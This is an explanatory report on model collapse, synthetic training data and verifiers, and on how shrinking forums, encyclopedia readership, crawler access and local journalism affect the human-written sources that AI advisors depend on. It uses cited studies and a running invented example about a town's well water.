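Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three define it as error on real data rising catastrophically, rising at all, or rising without limit. A fourth concerns whether synthetic text weakens scaling laws, the regular improvement that models show as they get more data. In the other four, the model's output loses nearly all its variety, merges or drops whole categories, drops rare cases, or starts to include things that never occurred in the real data.

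The same result can count as collapse under some of these definitions but not others. In an experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen. Gerstgrasser et al. took the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because error had stopped rising. The bound of 1.64 in Gerstgrasser et al.'s own regression would also count as collapse under the stricter definition.

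The definitions can give different results even in the bell-curve example. With the unbiased estimate, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens because the mean drifts by a small random step every generation, not because the variance shrinks. The terminology remains unsettled, and *Context Collapse* (2026) still relies on the same list of eight definitions.

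Schaeffer and colleagues then weighed the literature by how closely each study resembled actual practice. They expect that synthetic text on the web will not make future models useless or increase their error without limit, because developers keep their old data and use better filters each year. They do expect some rare data to be lost, but say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this isn't an independent assessment of that dispute. Their prediction about rare data is more persuasive, though, because it goes against their generally optimistic view.

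One of their arguments holds for total collapse in a simple copying model, but not for the loss of individual facts. In that model, the number of generations before everything collapses into a single repeated item is proportional to the size of the dataset. The world has about a quadrillion tokens of public text, so they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But the chance that the fact about the Aldersby well survives depends on how many documents mention it, and hardly at all on how many other documents there are. Even with a quadrillion tokens, a fact with three copies would have a 60% chance of vanishing within ten generations if nobody kept the originals.

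### What a verifier has to know

Developers usually discard the bad parts of a model's output before training on the rest, and this can make synthetic text help later models rather than harm them. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines how good the selection has to be.

Their theoretical case is a yes-or-no question. A model labels a very large number of examples and gets a share p wrong, and a verifier then keeps right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. The next model learns the correct rule if p is below

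p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite if p is above it. At this threshold, the kept answers are half right and half wrong. A filter that keeps 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has a threshold of 95%, so it could rescue a model that was wrong 94% of the time.

No real filter is likely to be that powerful, because the result assumes unlimited data and random errors. Under those assumptions, a slight majority of right answers is enough, since the errors cancel out. More data would not correct a mistake that the model and the verifier share.

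Feng and colleagues also trained a model to find the eigenvalues of small grids of numbers, a calculation from linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. At least one of its 50 best candidates was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the model could not reliably pick out the good ones. When it chose among the 50 by its own confidence, its choice was within 1% in only 19.2% of cases.

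A new model trained on 10 million of the unverified answers did worse than the first model, even though it had 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Such a verifier is easy to build for this task, because a computer can work out the correct answer directly.

Choosing good machine-written text is much harder for news summaries. The researchers had Llama-2, an older model from Meta, summarise a large set of articles, and tried three ways of choosing the best summaries. Comparing them with summaries by professional writers worked best. A model trained on the top 12.5% chosen this way beat one trained on all of the professional summaries. Letting Llama-2 choose for itself also helped somewhat. Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2, but its choices were hardly better than random, so a model that writes well doesn't necessarily judge another model's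 work well.

The most successful verifier had access to the human-written answers. That is fine for testing whether selection works, but it can't show that a developer could do without those answers.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove, again for linear regression, that repeating the cycle of writing, checking and retraining many times moves the model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is right, the model approaches the truth, but if it is slightly wrong, the model may first improve and then get worse.

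As an invented example, suppose the nitrate level is 74 milligrams per litre, the model's first estimate is 90, and the verifier's estimate is 70. If each round of retraining halves the distance between the model and the verifier, the model's estimates are 90, 80, 75, 72.5 and 71.25. The second round brings the model within 1 of the true level, but each later round moves it further away, and its error approaches 4. A stricter verifier would move the estimates towards 70 faster. A developer who tests a method for two rounds may therefore be too optimistic about the results after twenty.

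In one experiment, Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated best. Its pictures became nearly as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, scoring 21.2 against 17.6 on a standard measure of difference from real images, where lower is better. But the verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

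We would expect this from the data processing inequality, since whatever a verifier knows counts as part of the sources. The verifier would need a test of the water from the eastern well.

In the same paper, Yi and colleagues retrained a small language model for 15 rounds on its own news summaries, without any selection. Its score fluctuated around the starting point, with no meaningful improvement and no collapse, which should reassure people who fear rapid decline. The articles it summarised were real in every round, which presumably kept its score stable.

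### Synthetic text in practice

Developers now deliberately train models on synthetic text. Most of the gains come from rewriting real pages, as Wang and colleagues did with facts from Wikipedia.

The effect of machine-written text depends on its proportion in the training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text gave no speed-up. Training only on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch gave notably worse results, especially with little data. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%.

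This fits the theory fairly well. A rephrased page stays close to its original, so c² should be small, while a textbook written from a model's memory contains any errors in that memory. But each model in the study trained on synthetic text only one step removed from its source, so the study doesn't show what happens when models repeatedly rephrase one another's output.

Deliberate use is also a favourable case, because the developer knows which pages are synthetic and can change the proportions. On the open web, machine-written pages are unlabelled. A natural test is to train identical models on web crawls from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and see whether those trained on the later crawls do worse.

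For *FineWeb* (2024), Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, trained two models with about 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 web crawls, using 27 billion tokens each time. To estimate how much text came from chatbots, it counted phrases they overuse, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". These became much more common in crawls from 2023 onwards, but the models trained on those crawls did not do noticeably worse. Hugging Face concluded that the synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm, but cautioned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

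That is useful but limited evidence against a sudden failure. The web changed in other ways over those years, and improvements elsewhere could have hidden some damage. The crawls also end in 2024, when machines had written less of the web. The scores came from general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which depend mostly on things that many pages repeat, so a model could lose rarely recorded facts, such as those about small-town wells, without scoring lower.

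A better test would ask about facts that appeared on only a few human-written pages, half from before 2022 and half from after. Researchers would train one model on the whole crawl and another on the same amount of text with as many machine-written pages removed as possible. If the first model did worse on the rare facts but matched the second on general tests, that would be good evidence of early collapse on the real web.

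### Rare facts and recent ones

Failure of the whole model is the least likely danger for an advisor's users, because a developer tests a new model before releasing it and can keep selling the old one if the new one is worse. A developer who still has text from before 2022 can also start again by training a model on it. Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally considered irreversible, but that applies to models trained in succession on one another's output. The experiments suggest that a modest share of human-written text prevents most of the measurable damage.

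Shumailov and colleagues expected the spread of machine-written text to give an advantage to companies that collected their data early. The advantage may be smaller than they expected, since anyone can download old crawls of the web from public archives. It will be larger where early companies hold licensed or private text that newcomers can't get.

Later models are more likely to lose rare facts than to produce nonsense, and the loss is harder to notice. A user can see that a chatbot has started writing nonsense, but can't see that it has lost a fact, because it might never have known that fact. Archived text protects well against this loss if it makes up a large enough share of the training data. Suppose a developer has one page of old text for every nine machine-written pages, and has the computing power to train on only a tenth of the total. If it samples at random, each old page has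 a one-in-ten chance of being included. Training on the old pages first would avoid this. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to level off when developers sample from a growing pool of text, but nobody has proved this, and average error is a poor measure of whether a model retains rare facts.

An advisor that can search has a second defence. Even if its model no longer holds the information about the well, the advisor can still find the old newspaper story if it is online and the search ranks it above machine-written pages.

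The archive offers no such protection for recent facts. The theories on both sides of the debate assume that the truth doesn't change, so in them old data never go out of date. In the regression of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, for example, the first batch of real examples is as useful in the hundredth generation as in the first. But a web crawl from 2021 contains nothing about the sample that the technician in Aldersby took last week.

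For events since 2022, people have to have made records, and developers have to find those records among the machine-written pages. Both problems also affect languages that had little text online before 2022, because their archives are small and even a moderate amount of machine translation can outweigh them.

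## Are question sites, encyclopedias and the open web shrinking?

To keep up with recent facts, AI advisors need people to keep publishing them openly. This is hard to measure because the amount people publish, the amount AI companies are allowed to collect, and the share of the web written by humans can change separately. For example, a forum can lose most of its contributors while its old pages stay open to crawlers, and the web can double in size through machine-written pages alone.

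### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

The best-documented decline is at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. People wrote about 110,000 questions and answers a week there in 2016 and about 60,000 a week in 2022. Six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, they wrote about 40,000 a week.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's part in this by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users mostly lived where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. The other two were for university-level and research-level mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time. Any change common to all five sites, such as a quiet week at New Year, cancels out. By the end of April 2023, posting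 on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other four.

The researchers treat 25% as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced activity on the comparison sites too. They also report that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different statistical method and found a drop of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, but much more slowly. At the earlier rate of about 7,000 fewer weekly posts each year, weekly posts would have fallen by about 3,500 in those six months instead of 20,000. But most of the decline since 2016 came before ChatGPT existed. Weekly posts had fallen by 80,000 to 30,000 by May 2024, and about 50,000 of that drop came before ChatGPT. Some of the earlier loss may have been harmless, since people need to post fewer new questions once the common ones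 have been answered.

Questions also accounted for less of the early drop than people often assume. For questions alone, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate a relative fall of 10%, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking. That is bad for AI advisors, which can learn little from unanswered questions.

### Which questions disappeared

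The decline would matter less if ChatGPT had replaced only questions that weren't worth asking in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked this using users' votes on posts. The share of posts with more downvotes than upvotes barely changed, so bad posts did not decline faster than others. Duplicates can't explain much of the decline either, since they make up only about 3% of posts. But votes don't show whether anyone would miss a post, because a clearly worded beginner's question can get upvotes even if the manual already answers it.

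Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied the difficulty of questions about Python, a popular programming language. They took 30 questions a day from November 2020 to November 2025 and used a language model to sort all 54,600 into basic, intermediate and advanced. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% before ChatGPT's release to 54% three years after it, while basic questions fell from about 33% to about 7% and intermediate ones from about 53% to about 35%.

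These are shares of a much smaller total. Across 30 programming languages, people were asking about 80% fewer questions by the end of the study than the earlier trend predicted. If the same drop applied to Python, people asked only 20 questions for every 100 expected on the old trend. About 11 of those 20 were advanced, compared with 15 of every 100 before, and only one or two were basic, compared with 33. The number of advanced questions therefore probably fell too, by perhaps a quarter. The loss may be larger, because Python declined more than less common languages did.

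The 80% figure allows for the decline before 2022, but not for anything else that changed at Stack Overflow afterwards. Nobody can repeat the comparison with other sites for this later period, because people in Russia and China have since gained access to good chatbots, and chatbots have become good at mathematics.

The difficulty labels are also rough. Four people sorted 324 questions by hand, and all four agreed on only 124. Han and colleagues tested the language model on those 124, so they know less about how it handles borderline cases. They also measured the complexity of the code in the questions by counting its branches and loops. Across the 13 languages with enough code to measure, complexity ended up only 4.9% above trend. Both measures suggest that questions got harder, but code complexity gives little support for a change as large as the difficulty labels imply.

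People seem to stop asking questions soonest about the languages for which chatbots have the most training text. Questions declined for all 30 languages, and tended to decline fastest for those with the most questions before ChatGPT, though that earlier volume explains only about a quarter of the variation between languages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same pattern in the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

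Han and colleagues go further and say that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in well-covered topics. Their numbers don't really establish this. After ChatGPT's release, the slope of the trend in the share of basic questions fell by 0.13 percentage points a week for common topics and 0.11 for rare ones. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but rare topics account for about 0.2% of the topic labels users attached, so there was much less data to detect a change.

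An AI advisor loses little when nobody posts another basic question about loops in Python, but the first basic question about a new tool may be the only public record of a problem. People still brought some of these newer questions to Stack Overflow. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface grew almost nineteenfold after ChatGPT's release, although from a tiny base. In the longer term, if beginners no longer start by asking easy questions, fewer of them may stay long enough to answer hard ones.

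### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Nothing comparable has happened at Wikipedia. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compares activity in twelve languages before and after ChatGPT's release, and finds a significant drop in page views only in Swedish. Editing changed in several languages, but ChatGPT is an unlikely cause because it was unavailable where most of those languages, such as Farsi and Vietnamese, are mainly spoken.

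Wikipedia's readership has since fallen. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views over the preceding months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. The foundation noticed the decline only after it got better at detecting bots and found that they had made many of the apparently human visits in the spring. Any count of Wikipedia's readers now depends on how well the foundation can tell people from bots.

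AI summaries in search results are one likely reason for the decline. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting websites charge AI systems for access, cites a Pew Research Center study of how 900 Americans browsed in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary in 1%. When it didn't, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Part of the gap between 8% and 15% may be because summaries appear more often for simple questions, which people can settle without clicking anything.

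If chatbots replace Wikipedia for some readers, the effect should be largest where a chatbot can give much the same information. To measure this overlap, Lyu and colleagues, in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), gave GPT-3.5 the titles of Wikipedia articles and asked it to write its own versions. They converted each original and GPT-3.5's version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. A high score suggests that a reader could use the chatbot instead, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is accurate, because a version with the wrong nitrate level for Aldersby would score almost as high as one with the right level.

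Reviews of this research disagree somewhat. Han and colleagues cite it as evidence that growth in views and edits has stalled, especially for content that chatbots can readily supply. Song and colleagues call the evidence mixed, with effects on reading that vary by topic and little effect on editing. Both summaries are consistent with a site losing readers faster than editors. Most editors start out as readers, so a loss of readers will eventually reduce the number of people who correct articles, but this may take years.

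*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier analysis with a commercial detector, which suggested that more than 5% of new articles on English Wikipedia were machine-written. The share across the whole encyclopedia is much smaller, because most articles are older than ChatGPT. English Wikipedia also allows quick deletion of machine-written pages that nobody has reviewed, so some of the new ones won't last. Other editions have made different choices, such as the Korean one with WikiVault.

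AI companies can collect all of this text freely, and they collect so much that it strains the site. Noroozian and colleagues report that the bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's images, video and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025.

### What crawlers may collect

Other websites have begun to restrict AI crawlers. The best-known study of this is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data. They examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of websites whose text appears in widely used training collections. According to the summary in *terms.txt*, almost none of these sites restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, robots.txt restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in the collections and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The second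 figure matters more for recent facts, because those sites publish new information.

Terms of service were stricter on paper, restricting the use of 45% of the text in C4, one of the collections. They often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

More recent figures suggest that advisors can still look up most of the web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.0% of websites barred the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search engine. About the same share barred the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to fetch a page when a user asks for it. For comparison, 4.0% barred Google's ordinary search crawler. More sites barred crawlers that collect training text, so an advisor may be able to consult a page that its developer can't use for training. But these percentages give every website the same weight, whether it is an abandoned blog or a national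 newspaper.

Because of licensing deals, some newspapers open their pages to one AI company but not to others. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. As a result, two equally capable advisors may have access to different facts about the same event.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and finds that the reputable sites block AI crawlers more often, and that the gap is growing. This doesn't prove that models have become less accurate, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. Developers can also give reputable sites more weight. Still, a developer that respects robots.txt has fewer good sources than one that ignores it.

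Noroozian and colleagues warn that such measures can shut out researchers and web archives as well as AI companies. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from saving most Reddit pages, because AI companies had been taking posts from the archive. A developer may not notice the loss for years, until the original page is gone and there is no copy.

### A quarter of the crawlable web

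*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how much of the web is AI-generated. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a non-profit. In the latest snapshot, about 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained writing that a language model had produced or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

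Because detectors make mistakes, the researchers could not simply count flagged pages. Suppose 300 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text. In tests, the main detector caught about 72.5% of machine-written English texts, so it would flag 218 of the 300. It also flagged 4.5% of human-written, English-only web pages, so it would wrongly flag 32 of the other 700. It would flag 250 pages in total, and someone who knew both error rates could work back from 250 to 300.

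To estimate how often the detector raised false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran it on pages from before 2022, when very few people used language models to write for the web. The false-alarm rate varied widely. The detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because it reacted to the layout text that some sites repeat on every page. A commercial detector from the same developer flagged only two of 20,100 pages from this period, and neither was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged. This is good evidence that the main detector's flags were mistakes and not early machine writing.

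The correction is much less reliable for other languages. In tests, the main detector caught only 36% of non-English machine-written text, and that text came from 2023 models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of non-English pages contain AI text, which corresponds to about six flagged pages in 100. If the detector catches half of such text instead, the estimate would fall to about 12%. The published range of 15.4% to 18.4% is therefore probably too narrow.

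The study also used a second detector on pages containing English, but that detector did little better than chance on real web pages, according to the researchers' own model, so the results depend mostly on one detector. The English estimate is still fairly convincing because the researchers could measure false alarms on the same kinds of pages they were studying.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
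|---|---|
| All | about 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5% |

The low figures for government and university sites are encouraging, since advisors often need their records. The last row is less encouraging because it covers small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and would probably include the Aldersby weekly. Pages with no substitute are therefore often on the kind of site where machine text is most common.

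The measure also includes human work that a model has edited. If the council clerk in Aldersby asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in her minutes, the page may count as AI-edited even though she attended the meeting and recorded what happened. A reporter's careful story and another person's rewritten copy of it would both count as human-written. The share of AI text is therefore a poor measure of how many pages contain a new observation.

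The machine share could have reached 24% without people writing any less. If people had kept publishing 100 pages and machines had added 32, the machine share would be 24%. Common Crawl's page totals can't show whether people are writing less, because Common Crawl decides how much of the web to copy and can't copy sites that block it. If a tenth of the human-written pages closed to crawlers and nothing else changed, the measured machine share would rise from 24% to 26%.

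The faster growth since early 2025 appears to conflict with measurements by the firm Graphite, which Visokay and colleagues cite. Graphite found that the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. When AI's share of new pages is constant, its share of all pages would normally grow more slowly. Both findings may still be right, because Visokay and colleagues also count edited text, other languages and pages that aren't articles, such as a hair salon's website. Site owners can also replace the text on old pages.

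These figures leave out most social media, which Common Crawl can't reach. *Machines in the Crowd?* cites an estimate that machines wrote about 2.5% of a large sample of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. That is far below the share on ordinary websites, but the estimate is more than two years old.

### Fewer discussions, or private ones

The fall at Stack Overflow may exaggerate how much knowledge has disappeared. Many programmers now describe their bugs to a chatbot in as much detail as they once would have on the forum. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the same reasoning may have moved into private chats, companies' internal pages and training data, where researchers can't count it. They conclude that figures from a single platform aren't enough to tell this shift from a real loss.

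Some evidence suggests that discussion among programmers has moved elsewhere. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers during the months when Stack Overflow lost activity, so programmers hadn't simply stopped talking to each other in public. *Coding Alone?* (2026) follows developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Over time, developers' output became a weaker guide to how much they took part in public reviews and comments. Exchanges with new people and other projects declined less than the rest. The missing exchanges may have moved elsewhere or may never have taken place.

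Only AI companies have the data to test whether knowledge has moved from public forums into private chats. They could take a random sample of chats about programming, remove personal details and have independent programmers count the solved problems that no public page covers. A high count would mean that it has. If most chats instead repeated answers that were already online, the forums would have lost little of value.

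If discussion has moved from public forums to private chats with AI, the effect differs between advisors. Anyone can read a forum post, but only the participants and the company that runs the chatbot can read a chat. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this gives the leading developers an advantage over new competitors, who have less open text to use.

When people solve problems in private chats instead of posting solutions on forums, AI companies with many users can see more of those solutions, while companies with few users see fewer. Suppose five people solve the same obscure bug. If each has a one-in-five chance of posting the solution on a forum, there is a 67% chance that at least one will, and then every advisor can find it. If all five solve it in private chats instead, a company with 60% of the users has a 99% chance of seeing at least one of those chats. The chance is still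 67% for a company with 20% of the users, but it falls to 23% for one with 5%.

In this example, a company gains from the move if its share of users is larger than the share of people who would have posted their solutions. Probably far fewer than 20% would have posted. If the figure were 1%, even the company with 5% of users would see more solutions in chats than it could have found on the forum. Developers might then build better advisors than they could when most people kept their solutions to themselves.

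But an AI company doesn't necessarily learn from the chats it sees. Users often leave without saying whether the advice worked, and nobody else is there to point out mistakes, as other programmers do on a forum. Many customers, especially businesses, don't let AI companies train on their conversations. Even when they do, a solution from a chat may not help anyone else until the company trains its next model, while a forum post can appear in search results within days.

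An advisor that works for a single client and keeps everything confidential is in the worst position. Even with an enormous budget, it sees no other user's chats and adds nothing that other advisors could find. If everyone had such an advisor, no company would see the five solutions, and each person who met the bug would have to solve it again. Confidentiality is part of what makes a private advisor trustworthy, so its developer can't easily give it up to fix this.

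The same thing could happen with the water in Aldersby. If ten households notice a strange taste and post about it on the town's forum, a neighbour may see the pattern and call the laboratory. If each household asks its own advisor instead, all ten may get the sensible suggestion to run the tap for a minute, and none will know that the others noticed the taste too.

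## Are news reporting and scientific and official records holding up?

Volunteers write most forum posts and encyclopedia articles, but somebody has to pay for court reports, clinical trials and price surveys. This paid work puts many facts on record for the first time. American newspapers have been losing journalists for decades. Science has plenty of new papers but too few people to check them. Governments still publish most of their statistics, but they have dropped some and collect others less completely.

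### Fewer reporters

When the journalist Molly Parker began covering the federal courthouse in Benton, Illinois, in 2026, people who worked there had trouble remembering when anyone from the local press had last attended a hearing, according to NPR Illinois' *Southern Illinois Source injects hope into dragging downstate news landscape* (2026). The court keeps its own files, so an AI advisor might still find out who won a case. But it would be much less likely to learn that a dozen cases involved the same landlord, unless someone had thought to look.

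Northwestern University's journalism school, Medill, counts local news outlets every year. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026) reports that 170 US newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. This left 238 of roughly 3,100 counties with no local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier. About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004.

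Many of the surviving papers have very few staff. *The Southern Illinoisan* has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Nationally, there are the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 people, down from 8.2 in 2025 and about 40 in 2002, according to an index from Rebuild Local News (2026) and the software company Muck Rack.

Generative AI came too late to cause most of the job losses at US newspapers. Newspapers had more than 450,000 jobs in 1990 and have since lost 82% of them, according to the newsletter post *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*. The Courier-Herald cites federal data showing that 91,500 were left in 2024. These figures imply that about 97% of the loss had happened by 2024, the year Google began showing AI summaries above its search results. The jobs include printing and advertising as well as reporting.

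Tim Franklin, who founded Medill's local news programme, explains the decline of local newspapers in WVXU's *In a landscape of local news loss* (2026). Advertising used to bring in 75 to 80% of newspapers' revenue, but advertisers followed readers to social media and other platforms. Newspapers then turned to subscriptions, but people tired of paying for so many services. More recently, AI has become a problem because papers rely on search engines to send them readers who might subscribe. Franklin was discussing the *Toledo Blade*, a 190-year-old Ohio paper whose owner plans to close it at the end of 2026 if nobody buys it.

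Some of the latest newspaper closures have even less to do with AI. The price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year, partly because American mills closed or stopped making it. The increase hurts small print weeklies most, and they are often the only outlet covering a town.

### What AI summaries do to readership

The best evidence that AI takes readers away from publishers comes from an experiment in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up. Most participants didn't work out what the study was testing.

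Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked on ordinary results an average of 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 times when it didn't, so Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. In searches without an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that nothing else about the extension caused the difference. The researchers later reported a slightly larger reduction, 39.8%, in an article for ProMarket.

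People who saw Overviews didn't search more to compensate, and they were no more satisfied with their search experience. If searches that trigger an Overview would get clicks about as often as other searches when the summary is hidden, the summaries removed about 16% of all clicks on ordinary Google results (42% of 38%). The experiment covered websites of every kind, so the figure for news could be higher or lower.

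The Pew study of 900 Americans' browsing, described in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), also found fewer clicks when an Overview appeared, but it couldn't show that the Overview was the cause. The researchers collected the results pages in April 2025 for searches made in March, so some users may have seen a different page. Only 18% of those searches produced an Overview. The samples differ, but the gap between 18% and 42% suggests that Overviews became much more common within a year.

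Other figures show how far publishers' traffic has fallen, whatever the cause. The analytics company Chartbeat measured visits from Google to more than 2,500 sites for the Reuters Institute, and Truthout's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* quotes the results. Press Gazette's *AI content retrieval 'already eating away' at publisher businesses, court told* reports the results of a member survey that Digital Content Next, a trade body for large publishers, gave to a court. Claremont McKenna College summarises Medill's 2025 figures for large newspapers.

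| What was counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from Google search, Chartbeat, worldwide | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |
| Visits from Google search, Chartbeat, United States | November 2024 to November 2025 | −38% |
| Visits from Google search, trade body's members | May and June 2025, against a year earlier | −10% |
| Visits from Google search, trade body's members | same weeks of 2026, against a year earlier | −22% |
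| Unique visitors, trade body's members | 2023 to 2025 | −26% |
| Web traffic to 100 of the largest US newspapers | four years to 2025 | more than −45% |

Most of these declines are larger than the roughly 16% from the experiment, so Overviews probably don't explain all of them. The Reuters Institute says it isn't clear how much of the fall in Chartbeat's data is due to Overviews. Some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching, and Google also changes how it ranks pages. Medill's four-year period begins before ChatGPT existed.

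Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that total visits to large newspaper publishers dropped in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, but visits from search held steady until May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. After that, search visits and direct visits both fell. This fits the experiment, though Google also updated its ranking in August 2024, and the data can't separate the effects of the two changes.

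Some of these sources have a stake. Digital Content Next filed its figures in support of the *New York Times* and other publishers who are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and the Truthout article is by someone from an organisation with its own lawsuit against the same companies. But the experiment, which doesn't depend on publishers' figures, also found a substantial loss of clicks.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) finds that AI Overviews reduce visits to Wikipedia, but it cites another study in which they increased engagement on Reddit. Overviews cite Reddit unusually often, and few Reddit pages rank near the top of ordinary results, so Reddit has less search traffic to lose than a newspaper does and more to gain from being cited.

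Revenue has fallen much less than readership so far. The trade body's members reported that advertising revenue and total revenue each fell by 5% in 2025. Zhao and Berman found no drop in job postings for editorial staff, and their share of all postings rose. But most of the analysis stops at May 2024, before the worst of the decline in search traffic.

Since then some companies have cut staff and blamed falling traffic. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Keierleber's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026) reports that McClatchy, which owns the *Miami Herald* and the *Kansas City Star*, told employees in November 2026 that local journalism was no longer a viable business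 model. McClatchy cited lower traffic and fewer paying subscribers, according to Pew Research Center's *McClatchy turns to AI after local newspaper layoffs*. News executives expect search traffic to fall by another 43% over three years, as Fang notes.

Publishers can block AI companies' crawlers, but this doesn't seem to protect their readership. About three quarters of the top publishers in Zhao and Berman's study blocked crawlers from mid-2023 onwards. In the six weeks after a publisher blocked them, its visits fell by about 7% compared with publishers that hadn't. Some of the lost visits could have come from the crawlers, but a separate panel of human readers showed a similar, less precisely measured drop. Some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024. If others do the same, advisors may regain access to reporting that they can't use now.

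### Newspapers and funds that are growing

TheWrap's *Can the Washington Post Cut Its Way to Profit?* reports that the *New York Times* added 420,000 digital subscribers in its latest reported quarter, for a total of 13.8 million subscribers. The *Times*'s revenue rose by nearly 10%. Many subscribers also get games, recipes and product reviews, which help to pay for the reporting.

The *Washington Post* is close to breaking even after several years of heavy losses, partly because it cut hundreds of newsroom jobs and much of its international coverage in February 2026. AI advisors now have one fewer independent account of events in each country that lost its *Post* correspondent.

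Public trust in the press has risen too. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ trust in local and national news organizations increases* reports that 62% of American adults have at least some trust in national news organisations, up from 56% in 2025. For local news, the figure rose from 70% to 75%. People may therefore still want reporters' work even if they no longer visit newspaper websites to get it.

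New outlets are also opening. Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) identifies 287 local startups between 2022 and 2026. Most startups in Medill's 2025 count were in metropolitan areas, while many of the closures are in rural areas. More than two newspapers closed in the past year for every outlet that opened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026).

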